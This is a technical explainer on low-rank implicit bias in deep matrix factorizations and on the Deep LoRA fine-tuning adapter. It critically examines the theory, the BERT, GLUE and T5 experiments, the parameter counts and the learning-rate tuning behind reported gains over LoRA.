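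The comparison with narrow random factors is more informative because the two models have almost the same number of parameters. The compressed model was about 3 times faster, so its advantage comes mainly from where it starts and how it trains. It also needed fewer iterations, and that number hardly changed when the assumed rank $r$ was set above the true rank of 5. But it was faster in wall time only while $r$ was not much larger than the true rank, because a larger $r$ makes each of its steps slower and the extra width helps the random model.

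These results come from synthetic targets of exactly low rank. The fivefold speedup also assumes the user knows the rank, since that run used $r=5$ for a target of rank 5.

### Starting from the singular vectors of the data

Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Low-Dimensional Compression of Overparameterized Models*, compress deep factorizations with a different method that requires no gradient of a full-width model. They choose a width $\hat r$ at least as large as the true rank, fill the hidden entries of the data matrix with zeros, and compute the $\hat r$ strongest singular directions of the result. The last factor starts as the output directions, the first as the input directions, and every factor in between as an $\hat r$-by-$\hat r$ identity matrix, each multiplied by $\varepsilon$.

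Kwon and colleagues train the outer factors faster than the inner ones, by a factor of 5 in the matrix experiments, whereas Yaras and colleagues train theirs 100 times more slowly. In Yaras and colleagues' method, the outer matrices $U$ and $V$ come in addition to the $L$ blocks, start with columns of length one, and only supply directions. In Kwon and colleagues' method, the outer matrices are two of the $L$ factors, start at 0.001, and must grow for the product to reach the target.

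Yaras and colleagues try to reproduce the path of the wide model, while Kwon and colleagues try to improve on it. If the whole target is visible, the model of Kwon and colleagues starts with exactly the target's singular directions. When all factors use the same learning rate, each singular value evolves separately, as in the special initialization that Saxe and colleagues studied. A wide model with a random orthogonal initialization first has to align with those directions.

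Kwon and colleagues proved that, under gradient flow and full observation, the compressed model's error never exceeds the wide model's. The proof assumes that both models fit the target's singular values one after another, and that the wide model's singular directions exactly match the target's once it has fitted them. Their experiments support this assumption, but they did not prove it. The argument also does not extend directly to missing entries because, as they explain in the preprint *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023), the initial directions are then only estimates, so the singular values no longer evolve separately.

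The method still worked in experiments with missing entries. On a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 10 with about 30% of its entries visible, a three-factor compressed model had a lower recovery error than the wide model throughout training. Alternating minimization, a standard method that optimizes two factors in turn, fitted the visible entries but failed to recover the hidden ones, because the chosen width was larger than the true rank.

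Kwon and colleagues also used the MovieLens 100K film ratings, which are only approximately low-rank. They trained on 80% of the ratings and measured the error on the rest. The compressed model, with a width of 10, matched the wide model's error in less time. Alternating minimization, which used two factors, improved faster at first, but both three-factor models ended with a lower error. This is some evidence that deep factorizations can predict hidden entries in real data well. The earlier MovieLens run by Arora and colleagues did not measure the error on hidden entries. The comparison does not show that depth caused the lower error, because the two-factor method also used a different training algorithm.

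## Which results still hold inside a nonlinear network?

The speed law still holds for an adapter in a nonlinear network if the activation functions are smooth, the factors start balanced and the steps are very small. The theorem about fixed directions does not carry over, because its proof assumes squared error and an unchanging low-rank target. People usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which violates the assumptions of both results. The evidence for a low-rank bias in real fine-tuning is therefore mostly empirical.

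An adapter is linear even inside a nonlinear network. For an input $x$, a layer with a three-factor adapter computes $W_0x + W_3W_2W_1x$. The network applies its nonlinear functions before and after this sum, never between the factors.

### Why the speed law carries over

If only one adapter trains and the rest of the network is frozen, the loss is a function of the adapter's product matrix $\Delta W$ alone. Arora and colleagues analyzed this setting in 2019. Their theorem also requires the loss to be analytic, and BERT's loss is, because it is a combination of analytic functions. These include the GELU activation, the softmax in the attention layers, and the normalization step, where a small added constant keeps the square root in the denominator away from zero.

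In real fine-tuning, the other adapters train at the same time, so the loss as a function of one $\Delta W$ keeps changing. The derivation allows for this. Let $G(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta W$ at time $t$, with every other weight at its current value. In the proof that training preserves balance, the same $G(t)$ appears in the equations for both neighboring factors, so it cancels out whatever it is. The remaining steps also use only the current gradient, so the speed law keeps its form:

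$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\;u_r^\top G(t)\,v_r .$$

Each of the 72 adapters in BERT would obey this equation with its own gradient. Weight decay adds the term $-L\lambda\sigma_r$.

If the surrounding network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the loss has kinks, so it is not analytic. The equation still holds between kinks as long as the singular values are distinct, but the theorem no longer covers the whole path.

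The law does not determine the pull on each singular value, which in a network depends on the training data and every other layer. If the pulls are about equal in many directions, many singular values grow together and the adapter does not end up low-rank.

Other trainable parts of the network may also fit the data before the product grows. If three factors start at 0.001, their product has singular values of $10^{-9}$. Under a constant pull of 1, a singular value takes a time of about 1,000 to reach 1 by the speed law, or 100,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01.

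### Why the fixed directions are only an analogy

In matrix factorization, most directions in each factor stay fixed because the target has low rank and never changes. A language model has no such target. Its gradient for one adapter is a sum over the tokens in a batch, and each term multiplies an error signal by that token's input vector. Yaras and colleagues used batches of 16 texts with up to 128 tokens each, so the sum can have up to 2,048 terms, more than enough to span all 768 dimensions.

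The proof would still work for any loss if every gradient $G(t)$ mapped the same $d-r$ input directions to zero and had outputs in the same $r$-dimensional subspace. The earlier construction would then give at least $d-2r$ fixed directions in each factor, and only weight decay would change their singular values. Whether fine-tuning gradients come close to this is an empirical question.

### What Adam changes

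Gradient descent changes each entry of a matrix in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides an average of each entry's recent gradients by their typical size, so when a gradient stays steady, Adam moves the entry by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size.

The effect of Adam's first step depends on the coordinates. For example, the gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Adam's first step changes all four entries by the same amount, which is a rank-one change along the stronger singular direction. In coordinates that follow the singular directions, the same gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Adam then changes both diagonal entries equally, so the weaker direction moves as much as the stronger one. Gradient descent takes equivalent steps in both coordinate systems.

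The compression proof relies on this property of gradient descent because the small blocks are rotated pieces of the full-width factors. Adam also disturbs directions that should stay fixed. For example, a gradient with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) maps the input (1, −2) to zero, so gradient descent does not change the matrix's output for that input. Adam's first step adds a multiple of the all-ones matrix, which maps (1, −2) to (−1, −1).

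The speed law changes as well. If a singular value $\sigma$ is the product of $L$ equal scalar factors and Adam moves each of them at speed $c$, then

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,c\,\sigma^{\,1-1/L}.$$

The exponent is half as large as under gradient descent, and the strength of the pull no longer appears. In the small problem $w_1+2w_2=5$ with diagonal factors, Adam starts with equal weights, moves them equally and ends at (1.67, 1.67), which has an effective rank of 2. Gradient descent with two factors ended at (0.16, 2.42). Adam can remove the low-rank bias completely in one coordinate system, while in another its first step can have a lower rank than the gradient. Neither theorem establishes which effect is stronger in a language model.

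A small starting scale also matters less with Adam. Yaras and colleagues chose a starting scale of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01 for their compressed adapter, so one full Adam step is ten times the starting size of the inner blocks. The earliest steps may be smaller in directions where the pull is weak. Each block's gradient is at first only a millionth of the pull, and Adam usually adds $10^{-8}$ to the denominator of its update, so a pull well below 0.01 produces much less than a full step. This may restore some of the preference for strong pulls.

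### Unequal learning rates and large steps

If factor $l$ has its own learning rate $c_l$, gradient flow no longer preserves balance. The quantity that stays constant is

$$\frac{W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}}{c_{l+1}} - \frac{W_lW_l^\top}{c_l}.$$

From a start near zero, a factor whose learning rate is 100 times smaller than its neighbor's ends up with singular values about a tenth as large. If the quantity above starts at zero, the speed law still has the same exponent, and its learning rate becomes the geometric mean of the factors' separate rates.

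In the compressed factorization, by contrast, the slow outer matrices start with singular values of 1 and the inner blocks start near zero. With $\gamma=0.01$, an outer singular value rises only from 1 to about 1.005 while the corresponding singular value of the adjacent inner block grows from 0.001 to 1, so the inner blocks produce nearly all the change in speed that the law describes.

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, exceeds $2/\eta$. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the first exact formula for the sharpness of every minimum of a deep factorization wide enough to fit any target. For two factors and a loss of half the squared error, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of the factors' largest singular values. At the flattest minima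 of a factorization of any depth $L$, it equals $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$, where $\sigma$ is the target's largest singular value. This is also the multiplier in the speed law, so the directions that learn fastest limit the step size.

In a test of the stability limit, a random 10-by-20 matrix was factorized into three factors, with gradient descent starting within $10^{-12}$ of a minimum. Training converged when the step size was below the limit. With larger steps, it moved away from that minimum, the error jumped, and training usually settled at another minimum.

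This escape from sharp minima need not balance the factors, because flatness at depth two requires balance only in the largest singular value. Ghosh and colleagues claimed that the flattest minima are balanced, but Kamber and Parhi give a counterexample with target singular values of 11, 2 and 1. Both factors have a largest singular value of $\sqrt{11}$, which makes the minimum as flat as possible, but they split the singular value 2 into 2/3 in one and 3 in the other. Kamber and Parhi also found a counterexample to Ghosh and colleagues' general description of the singular directions that can stay fixed.

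Ordinary networks often train close to this limit. Kamber and Parhi cite a 2021 finding by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that the sharpness typically hovers just above $2/\eta$ under gradient descent. The stability analysis is less reliable for the cross-entropy loss used in classification, because a quadratic can approximate that loss poorly near a minimum.

### Targets that are only nearly low-rank

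Real data rarely have exactly low rank, and a little random noise usually gives a matrix full rank. For a full-rank matrix, the subspace theorem guarantees no fixed directions. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* proves that the low-rank phase of training can survive such noise in a narrow setting. The clean target is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, the noise is a symmetric Gaussian matrix, and every entry of their sum is observed. All factors start at the same multiple of the identity, and gradient descent minimizes the squared error in small steps.

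With this initialization, every factor keeps the singular directions of the noisy target throughout training, so the result concerns only the order in which singular values grow.

The paper measures effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. If the eigenvalues are far enough apart and the initialization and step size are small enough, the effective rank stays close to that of the clean target's best rank-$k$ approximation for a period of training. The noise $E$ adds at most $2k\|E\|/\lambda_1$ to the difference, where $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of $E$ and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the clean target. For eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1 and $\|E\| = 0.1$, the best rank-two approximation has an effective rank of 1.5, and the noise adds at most 0.04 to the difference.

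The guarantee for the matrix itself is weaker because noise can mix directions whose eigenvalues are close together. In the same example, the noise term in the error bound is about 2.1, while the rank-two approximation has a Frobenius norm of 11.2. Training for long enough also fits the noise.

### What happened in BERT

Yaras and colleagues tested whether low rank emerges in a real model by attaching full-width three-factor adapters to all 72 attention and feedforward matrices in BERT. They fine-tuned the model on STS-B, a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. At the end of training, all the adapters had very low rank.

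They also compared each adapter's eight strongest input directions during training with its eight strongest at the end. The two sets became closely aligned early in training, and the loss kept falling afterwards. The alignment is unlikely to be chance, since two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap by only about 1% on average. The adapters apparently settled on their directions early and then learned mostly within them.

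This is the best direct evidence that the linear theory describes something real in language models, but it does not confirm the subspace theorem. The theorem is about the unused directions of each factor, while the measurement tracked the strongest directions of the product. Greedy learning, in which a few strong directions grow first and remain dominant, would produce the same measurement. The theorem also assumes square matrices, but two of the six adapted matrices in each BERT layer are 768 by 3,072.

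The starting scale may account for part of the low rank. If the factors started at 0.001, as in the compressed version, any direction that training did not change would stay close to zero in the product. The run used one small model and one dataset, and a low final rank does not by itself make the model more accurate.

### Networks with smooth activations throughout

The theory is less complete when the nonlinear functions lie between the trained matrices. Xu and colleagues proved an approximate version of the subspace theorem for a two-layer network $W_2\,\phi(W_1X)$ with $d$-dimensional inputs and $K$ outputs, where $K < d/2$. The activation $\phi$ must be zero at zero and have bounded first and second derivatives. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are whitened, the first layer starts as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small constant, and the second layer stays frozen. Training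 uses full-batch gradient descent on the squared error.

In suitable fixed coordinates, most learning takes place in one block of $W_1$ with $2K$ columns. Let $p=d-2K$. At each step, the change in each of the other three blocks, divided by $\sqrt p$, is at most a constant times

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\sigma_1(G)^2\,\frac{A^2}{p}+\sigma_{K+1}(G)^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the first layer, and $A$ measures how far the gradient's top $K$ singular directions have rotated since the start of training. The other blocks therefore change little if the gradient keeps its main directions and is close to rank $K$. In a linear network with $K$ outputs, the gradient has rank at most $K$, so the second term is zero.

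The bound applies to each step separately, so small changes could add up. By also assuming that the gradient shrinks exponentially, Xu and colleagues show that the bound rises and then fades, which keeps the total change finite but not necessarily small. They call this assumption quite strict outside their setting. In simulations of the exact setting with 64 input dimensions and four classes, the learning block accounted for almost all of the change in $W_1$, and training the second layer as well made hardly any difference.

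They then compared six activation functions in four-layer networks, using synthetic data with 32 dimensions and four classes. Three of the functions were smooth (ELU, GELU and SiLU) and three had a kink at zero (ReLU, Leaky ReLU and a randomized Leaky ReLU). In a linear network, the middle 24 singular directions of each hidden layer would stay fixed. In the smooth networks, these directions turned noticeably more slowly than in the others, and their singular values stayed closer to their initial values.

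The slope of the activation explains the difference. The gradient of the first layer is

$$G=\big((W_2^\top E)\odot\phi'(W_1X)\big)X^\top,$$

where $E$ now stands for the output error and $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. When the values in $W_1X$ are small, a smooth function has almost the same slope everywhere, so $G$ has nearly rank $K$. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of each value, however small it is. This acts like the mask in matrix completion and raises the rank. When Xu and colleagues reduced the initialization scale from 0.1 to 0.001, the weak singular values of the first gradient shrank in proportion with GELU but did not change with ReLU.

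The comparison of six activations favors the smooth ones because the networks that used them were nearly linear at the start. With 2,000 whitened inputs, the values entering the first activation were typically only about 0.02, and a smooth function is almost a straight line over such a small range.

Xu and colleagues also ran experiments closer to ordinary training, with cross-entropy loss, small batches and inputs that were not whitened. They tried momentum, Adam and Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. At least in small networks with smooth activations, the predicted block still accounted for most of the change in every hidden layer, but for a smaller share with Adam and Muon.

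They also tested the predicted directions on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes, by replacing hidden layers of width 784 with blocks of width 20. The small network's test loss and accuracy were almost the same as the full network's when these blocks started in the predicted directions. Training got stuck at a clearly worse solution when the blocks started in random directions.

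The same method worked less well in the classifier of an image network, VGG-16, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The small classifier nearly matched the full one when the rest of the network also trained, although it needed more epochs. When the rest was frozen, the small classifier was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, and doubling its width narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues used the same training settings for all versions, so the random directions might do better with different settings. They did not test transformers such as BERT.

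### ReLU networks

Results for ReLU networks are mixed. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2021) proved that even for a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the weights exactly describes which solution training reaches. This result is stronger than the evidence against norms in matrix factorization because it rules out every such function.

In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) proved that gradient flow on small ReLU networks may fail to minimize rank even approximately, and that this happens for most datasets of two examples. But they proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks are biased towards low rank in several settings, including when training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU classifiers, Xu and colleagues cite proofs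 that the first layer ends with a bounded stable rank under certain conditions on the data.

A weak form of the linear structure can also persist when a ReLU is added. Yaras and colleagues placed a ReLU between the factors of a three-factor model with a 1,000-by-1,000 target of rank 5. At the start of training, the five largest singular values of the middle factor's gradient were clearly larger than the rest. The rest were not zero, however, so the proof of fixed directions does not apply.

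None of the negative results contradicts the speed law for adapters, because they concern networks with a ReLU between the trained matrices.

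## How does Deep LoRA work, and what did its experiments find?

Deep LoRA is a LoRA adapter with three extra small matrices in the middle. Its update starts very close to zero, in directions taken from the first gradient. Yaras and colleagues found that it beat ordinary LoRA when training examples were scarce. With 1,024 examples per task, its average advantage across eight language tasks was 0.028. In one test it also left most of the model's weight matrices almost unchanged. But the two adapters can represent the same updates, and the experiments changed several training settings at once, so the results do not show that the extra depth caused the improvement.

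### From full-width factors to small ones

The method compresses the full-width, three-factor adapters that ended up with low rank in BERT. It has five steps:

1. Give each weight matrix an adapter of three full-width factors, each a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\varepsilon=0.001$.
2. Compute the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the first factor of each adapter.
3. Use that gradient to choose $r$ input directions, the columns of $V$, and carry them through the starting factors to get $r$ output directions, the columns of $U$.
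4. Replace the full-width factors with three $r$-by-$r$ blocks, each starting at 0.001 times the identity.
5. Train the blocks, $U$ and $V$ together with Adam. The blocks use a learning rate of 0.01, while $U$ and $V$ use $\gamma=0.01$ times that rate, or 0.0001.

For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$W_0x + U\,\widetilde W_3\,\widetilde W_2\,\widetilde W_1\,V^\top x .$$

After training, the user can add the product to $W_0$, as with LoRA.

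The second step takes less computation than it might seem. Let $G$ be the gradient with respect to the whole adapter. By the chain rule, the gradient for the first factor is $(W_3W_2)^\top G$. The product $W_3W_2$ starts as an orthogonal matrix times one millionth, so the first factor's gradient is a rotated copy of $G$, a million times smaller. Because the adapter is added to the pretrained matrix, $G$ is also the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for that matrix. One ordinary backward pass through the model therefore gives $G$ for every adapter.

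Choosing the directions is harder in Deep LoRA than in matrix factorization, where the small model kept $2r$ directions for a target of rank $r$. Deep LoRA keeps only $r$ directions, which by the theorem's count is enough for a target of rank $r/2$, or rank 4 at the usual setting of $r=8$. A language model's gradient is also rarely zero in any direction, so step 3 needs a rule for deciding which directions are weak enough to drop. Yaras and colleagues define the selection only for gradients that are exactly zero in the dropped directions.

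The chosen directions are therefore estimates that training has to correct. Balzano and colleagues give a similar reason for the slow outer updates: fine-tuning has no strictly low-rank target, so the updates do not stay in one fixed subspace. They compare the unequal rates to LoRA+, a LoRA variant that trains $A$ and $B$ at different speeds.

Relative to their starting sizes, the inner blocks can change much more than 100 times as fast as $U$ and $V$. In a 768-by-8 matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, a typical entry is about 0.036, so a full Adam step of 0.0001 changes it by 0.3%. A full step of 0.01 in an inner block is ten times the block's starting scale. At the start, $U$ and $V$ barely move because their gradients are a billionth of the pull from the data, which is usually less than the $10^{-8}$ that Adam adds to its denominator. Early learning therefore happens mostly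 in the blocks, in nearly fixed directions, and $U$ and $V$ begin to adjust once the blocks have grown.

### Three inner factors or one?

Published descriptions differ on how many small matrices the adapter contains. Yaras and colleagues state that Deep LoRA needs $3r^2$ more trainable parameters per adapted matrix than LoRA, which implies three $r$-by-$r$ matrices. Balzano and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, write the adapter as $CBA$, with a single $r$-by-$r$ matrix $B$.

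The size of BERT helps to settle the question. Monhart (2025), in *Low-rank matrix factorization for compressing Transformers*, lists six weight matrices in each of its 12 blocks, 72 in all, and a total of about 110 million parameters. At $r=8$, three inner factors add

$$3\times 8^2\times 72 = 13{,}824$$

parameters, or 0.013% of the model. One inner factor would add 4,608, or 0.004%. The figure that Yaras and colleagues report is roughly 0.01%, which fits three.

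The measured ranks also suggest that there are three inner factors rather than one. The columns of $U$ and $V$ start with length one, so with a single inner factor the adapter would start with eight singular values of 0.001. All eight would count towards the numerical rank, and training would have to shrink them a hundred-thousandfold before the adapter had numerical rank zero. Most of the trained Deep LoRA adapters had rank zero, which is much easier to explain if three inner factors multiply to $10^{-9}$ at the start.

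The number of inner factors also matters for the theory, because a single factor would lose most of the low-rank bias that the design is meant to exploit. If $U$ and $V$ stay nearly fixed during gradient descent, a model with one inner factor trains a small matrix directly, and each singular value $\sigma$ grows at a speed that does not depend on its size. With three inner factors, the speed is proportional to $\sigma^{4/3}$, as in any balanced product of depth three.

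The notation with one small factor may come from a control experiment in the original paper, which used a narrow, randomly initialized adapter made of three matrices. Deep LoRA itself multiplies five matrices, but it is called a "three-layer" adapter because it compresses a full-width product of three matrices.

### The same updates, reached by a different path

LoRA and Deep LoRA can represent exactly the same updates, which are all matrices of rank at most $r$. Deep LoRA therefore does not remove the limit on rank, as a full-width adapter would, and neither method can fit a task that needs a rank-12 update at $r=8$. Any difference in accuracy has to come from where training starts and how it proceeds.

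LoRA and Deep LoRA also train almost the same number of parameters. With $r=8$ on all 72 matrices, LoRA trains 1,327,104 and Deep LoRA trains 1,340,928, about 1% more. Based on parameter count alone, we would expect Deep LoRA to overfit slightly more.

LoRA and Deep LoRA start from very different initializations. For LoRA, Yaras and colleagues set $B$ to zero and drew the entries of $A$ with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an 8-by-768 matrix singular values of about 28. At LoRA's learning rate of 0.0001, the first full Adam step moves every entry of $B$ by 0.0001, giving the adapter a Frobenius norm of about 0.2. Deep LoRA's first step gives a norm of at most about 0.0005, even if every entry of every block moves by the full 0.01. LoRA's first step therefore changes the model roughly 400 times as much, or more.

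This matters because a small initialization strengthens the low-rank bias by itself. Common LoRA software draws the entries of $A$ with a standard deviation of around 0.02 at this width, about a fiftieth of the value used here. The experiments do not include a LoRA adapter with much smaller initial values in $A$, which would have separated the effect of depth from that of scale.

Yaras and colleagues also say Deep LoRA is simpler to set up because users don't need to tune $r$ and the scale $\alpha$ carefully. Deep LoRA has no $\alpha$, but it adds the initialization scale $\varepsilon$ and the ratio $\gamma$. They report that $\gamma$ can be chosen fairly freely, and they used $\varepsilon=0.001$ throughout. Users have fewer settings to tune only if these choices also work well for other models.

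### Results with 1,024 examples

The main test used GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. For each of eight tasks, Yaras and colleagues drew 1,024 training examples at random, trained both adapters on them with a batch size of 16 until the training loss converged, and scored both on the full validation set. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds.

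The paper reports the average gap between the methods and the variance of that gap. The variances are tiny compared with the gaps, but the standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances, are much larger. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published variances. The final column is the average gap divided by its standard error. With ten trials, a value above 2.26 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

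| Task | Deep LoRA minus LoRA | Standard deviation between trials | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | +0.090 | 0.045 | 6.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | +0.048 | 0.030 | 5.1 |
| RTE (entailment) | +0.029 | 0.045 | 2.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | +0.019 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | +0.018 | 0.008 | 7.3 |
| MNLI (entailment) | +0.011 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
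| QQP (duplicate questions) | +0.005 | 0.014 | 1.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | +0.004 | 0.032 | 0.4 |

Deep LoRA had the higher average score on all eight tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. The evidence for an improvement is strong on CoLA, QNLI and STS-B. The gain on SST-2 is barely significant at the 5% level, and the gain on RTE could fall on either side of that threshold because its published variance is rounded. The differences on MNLI, QQP and MRPC could be due to chance.

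CoLA contributes 40% of the overall average gain of 0.028, and the average gain over the other seven tasks is 0.019. The overall average also combines different metrics. GLUE scores CoLA with a correlation coefficient that is zero for a model that gives every sentence the same label, and STS-B with a correlation between predicted and human ratings, while most of the other scores are accuracies.

The paper gives only the differences between scores, so the reason for the 0.09 gap on CoLA is unclear. LoRA could, for example, have typically scored about 0.40 and Deep LoRA about 0.49, which would suggest that Deep LoRA generalizes better. LoRA could also have failed completely in some of the ten runs and done about as well as Deep LoRA in the rest, which would suggest that LoRA's training was unstable at the chosen settings.

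### Fewer examples and larger ranks

Yaras and colleagues also trained on STS-B with 16, 64 and 256 examples, running 20 trials at each size. Deep LoRA scored higher at every size, with the largest gap at 16. This would be expected if Deep LoRA reduces overfitting, since models tend to overfit more when data are scarce. Similarly, in the matrix completion experiments, depth three had an advantage over depth two only when few entries were visible.

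Both methods were tuned on STS-B with 1,024 examples. The best learning rate can depend on dataset size, so the gap at 16 examples might partly reflect how well each method's setting carries over to a smaller dataset. With 16 examples and a batch size of 16, every step also uses the whole training set, which removes the random variation between batches that can itself limit overfitting.

Yaras and colleagues next varied $r$, again on STS-B with 16 examples but with only five trials per setting. LoRA got worse when $r$ was too large, while Deep LoRA avoided what they call "catastrophic overfitting". If this holds more widely, a user could choose a large $r$ for all 72 matrices, and training would determine how much of it is used.

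*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for LoRA's deterioration. It derives an excess error proportional to the chosen rank $r$, regardless of the rank the task needs, so doubling $r$ beyond the task's rank doubles the excess error. It treats the number of parameters as decisive and finds no benefit from implicit regularization in LoRA. By that reasoning, Deep LoRA should deteriorate at least as fast, since it can represent the same updates and has slightly more parameters. Deep LoRA's stability in the experiment would then have to come from the training path, as the theory of deep factorizations would suggest.

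But this comparison has the least evidence behind it. It covers one task, at the sample size where Deep LoRA already had its largest lead, and the paper does not report retuning the learning rate for each $r$. LoRA's best learning rate can change with the rank, so a rate tuned at $r=8$ might put LoRA at a disadvantage at larger ranks.

### Generating text with T5

In all the tests so far, the model assigns a label or a score. To see whether the advantage extends to writing, Yaras and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, another early Google language model, on the E2E dataset, where the task is to turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. They used 16 training examples, ran ten trials, and kept the settings from the BERT experiments.

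They scored the descriptions against reference texts written by people:

| Measure | Deep LoRA minus LoRA |
|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.033 |
| ROUGE-1 | +0.032 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.056 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.061 |
| ROUGE-Lsum | +0.047 |
| METEOR | −0.0004 |

The five positive results out of six are weaker evidence than they seem, because BLEU and the four versions of ROUGE all count words or word sequences that the output shares with the reference, so they tend to rise together. METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word, shows no difference. Deep LoRA may have learned the phrasing of the references better without conveying the facts any better. The paper gives no variances for this experiment, so it is unknown how much the scores vary by chance.

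It is encouraging that Deep LoRA worked on a different model and a different kind of task without new tuning. But LoRA was not tuned for T5 either, and its learning rate may have suited the new task less well.

### What the extra factors cost, and what compression gains

Deep LoRA adds little time or memory to a training step. On one V100 graphics processor, a step took 106 milliseconds, about 4% more than LoRA's 102, and used 12.65 gigabytes of memory, about 1% more than LoRA's 12.53. These figures exclude the time to compute the initial gradient and the number of steps each method needed, so they cannot be used to compare total training time.

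Yaras and colleagues suggest training $U$ and $V$ with plain stochastic gradient descent, since their directions start close to their final ones. This would save memory because Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, and $U$ and $V$ hold 99% of the parameters. In this experiment, though, two 32-bit numbers for each of 1.3 million parameters take up only about 11 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the total memory.

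Another experiment tested whether the compression is useful by comparing three adapters on STS-B with 16 examples: the full-width product, Deep LoRA, and a narrow three-factor product with random starting values. Deep LoRA converged much like the full-width adapter despite having far fewer parameters. The narrow random adapter took much longer to train.

This is good evidence that Deep LoRA reproduces the behavior of the full-width adapter in a real network, where no theorem guarantees it. It is weaker evidence that the directions taken from the first gradient matter, because the random adapter also has three matrices instead of five and lacks the outer matrices, whose columns start at length one. Narrow random factors also learn slowly at first in matrix factorization. A fairer control would keep all five matrices and their starting sizes but choose $U$ and $V$ at random. Xu and colleagues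 ran this kind of comparison in their small image classifiers and found that the chosen directions mattered there.

The experiments also don't include a two-factor version of the same design. This version would initialize two small blocks between $U$ and $V$, at a scale that gives the same starting product of $10^{-9}$, and use the same unequal learning rates. If it matched Deep LoRA, the third factor would account for little of the improvement.

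### The rank of the trained adapters

After fine-tuning on 256 examples from STS-B, every LoRA adapter had numerical rank 8, the maximum. Most Deep LoRA adapters had ranks between 0 and 4, and more than half of the 72 had rank 0. Yaras and colleagues conclude that Deep LoRA selects a suitable rank for each matrix and that this prevents overfitting.

Part of the difference follows from how they count. A singular value counts only if it exceeds $10^{-8}$ as well as a cutoff of about a ten-thousandth of the largest one. The calculation for the start of training is short. Each of the three blocks has singular values of 0.001 and the outer matrices have singular values of 1, so the adapter begins with

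$$1\times 0.001^3\times 1 = 10^{-9}$$

in each of its eight directions. That is a tenth of the threshold. An untrained Deep LoRA adapter therefore has a numerical rank of zero, and any direction that training leaves alone continues to count as zero by construction. If the blocks had started at 0.003 instead of 0.001, the starting product would have been $2.7\times10^{-8}$, and the same unused directions would have counted towards the rank unless another singular value in the adapter had grown large enough for the relative cutoff to exclude them.

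LoRA also begins with rank zero, because $B$ is zero, but its first steps are large and reach all eight directions of a random $A$. Once a LoRA direction is above the cutoff, it counts fully toward the numerical rank even if it contributes almost nothing. An adapter with one singular value of 1 and seven of 0.001 would have a numerical rank of 8 but an effective rank of 1.06. Balzano and colleagues describe the same results as showing lower "effective ranks" for Deep LoRA, but the histogram plots the numerical rank. The effective rank of both sets of adapters would tell us more.

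The rank-zero adapters are still a real finding, because an adapter whose largest singular value is below $10^{-8}$ has practically no effect on the model, whatever threshold one prefers. It is also surprising that so many stayed that small, since a direction only has to grow tenfold to pass the threshold. That happens when its singular value in each block rises from 0.001 to about 0.0022, and one full Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01 is nearly nine times as large as that change.

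Weak gradients could explain it, since Adam's earliest steps are smaller where the gradient is weak. But even a steady gradient of 0.001 would move a block entry by about 0.0009 in the first step and past the threshold in the second. The gradients in these matrices must have been much weaker than that, or have kept changing sign, or the directions must have grown at first and later shrunk. The paper does not report which of these happened. In the second and third cases, Adam's large steps would explain the result as much as the theory of gradient descent on deep products would.

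If more than half of the matrices need no change, a simpler method may do just as well. One could fine-tune with Deep LoRA once, note which adapters have a rank above zero, and then train ordinary LoRA on only those matrices. Good results would suggest that the benefit comes from leaving most of the matrices unchanged. One could also cut each trained LoRA adapter down to its few strongest singular directions and score the model again. If low rank itself prevents overfitting, the score should rise. Without such tests, we know only that lower rank and better accuracy occurred together, so Balzano and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that the lower ranks explain the better accuracy.

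Lower-rank adapters take less storage, regardless of their accuracy. A 768-by-768 adapter of rank 2 can be stored as two thin matrices with 3,072 numbers in total, compared with 12,288 at rank 8, and an adapter of rank zero needs no storage.

### Was LoRA at its best?

Yaras and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method by testing four values, each ten times the one before, on STS-B with 1,024 examples. LoRA did best at 0.0001 and Deep LoRA at 0.01. The team then used these rates for every other task and sample size.

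The learning rates tried were tenfold apart, so the search could have missed LoRA's best rate if it was, for example, 0.0003. Deep LoRA did best at the highest rate tried, so it might have done better at an even higher one. These gaps in the search could favor either method, and on tasks other than STS-B there is no way to tell which one lost more performance.

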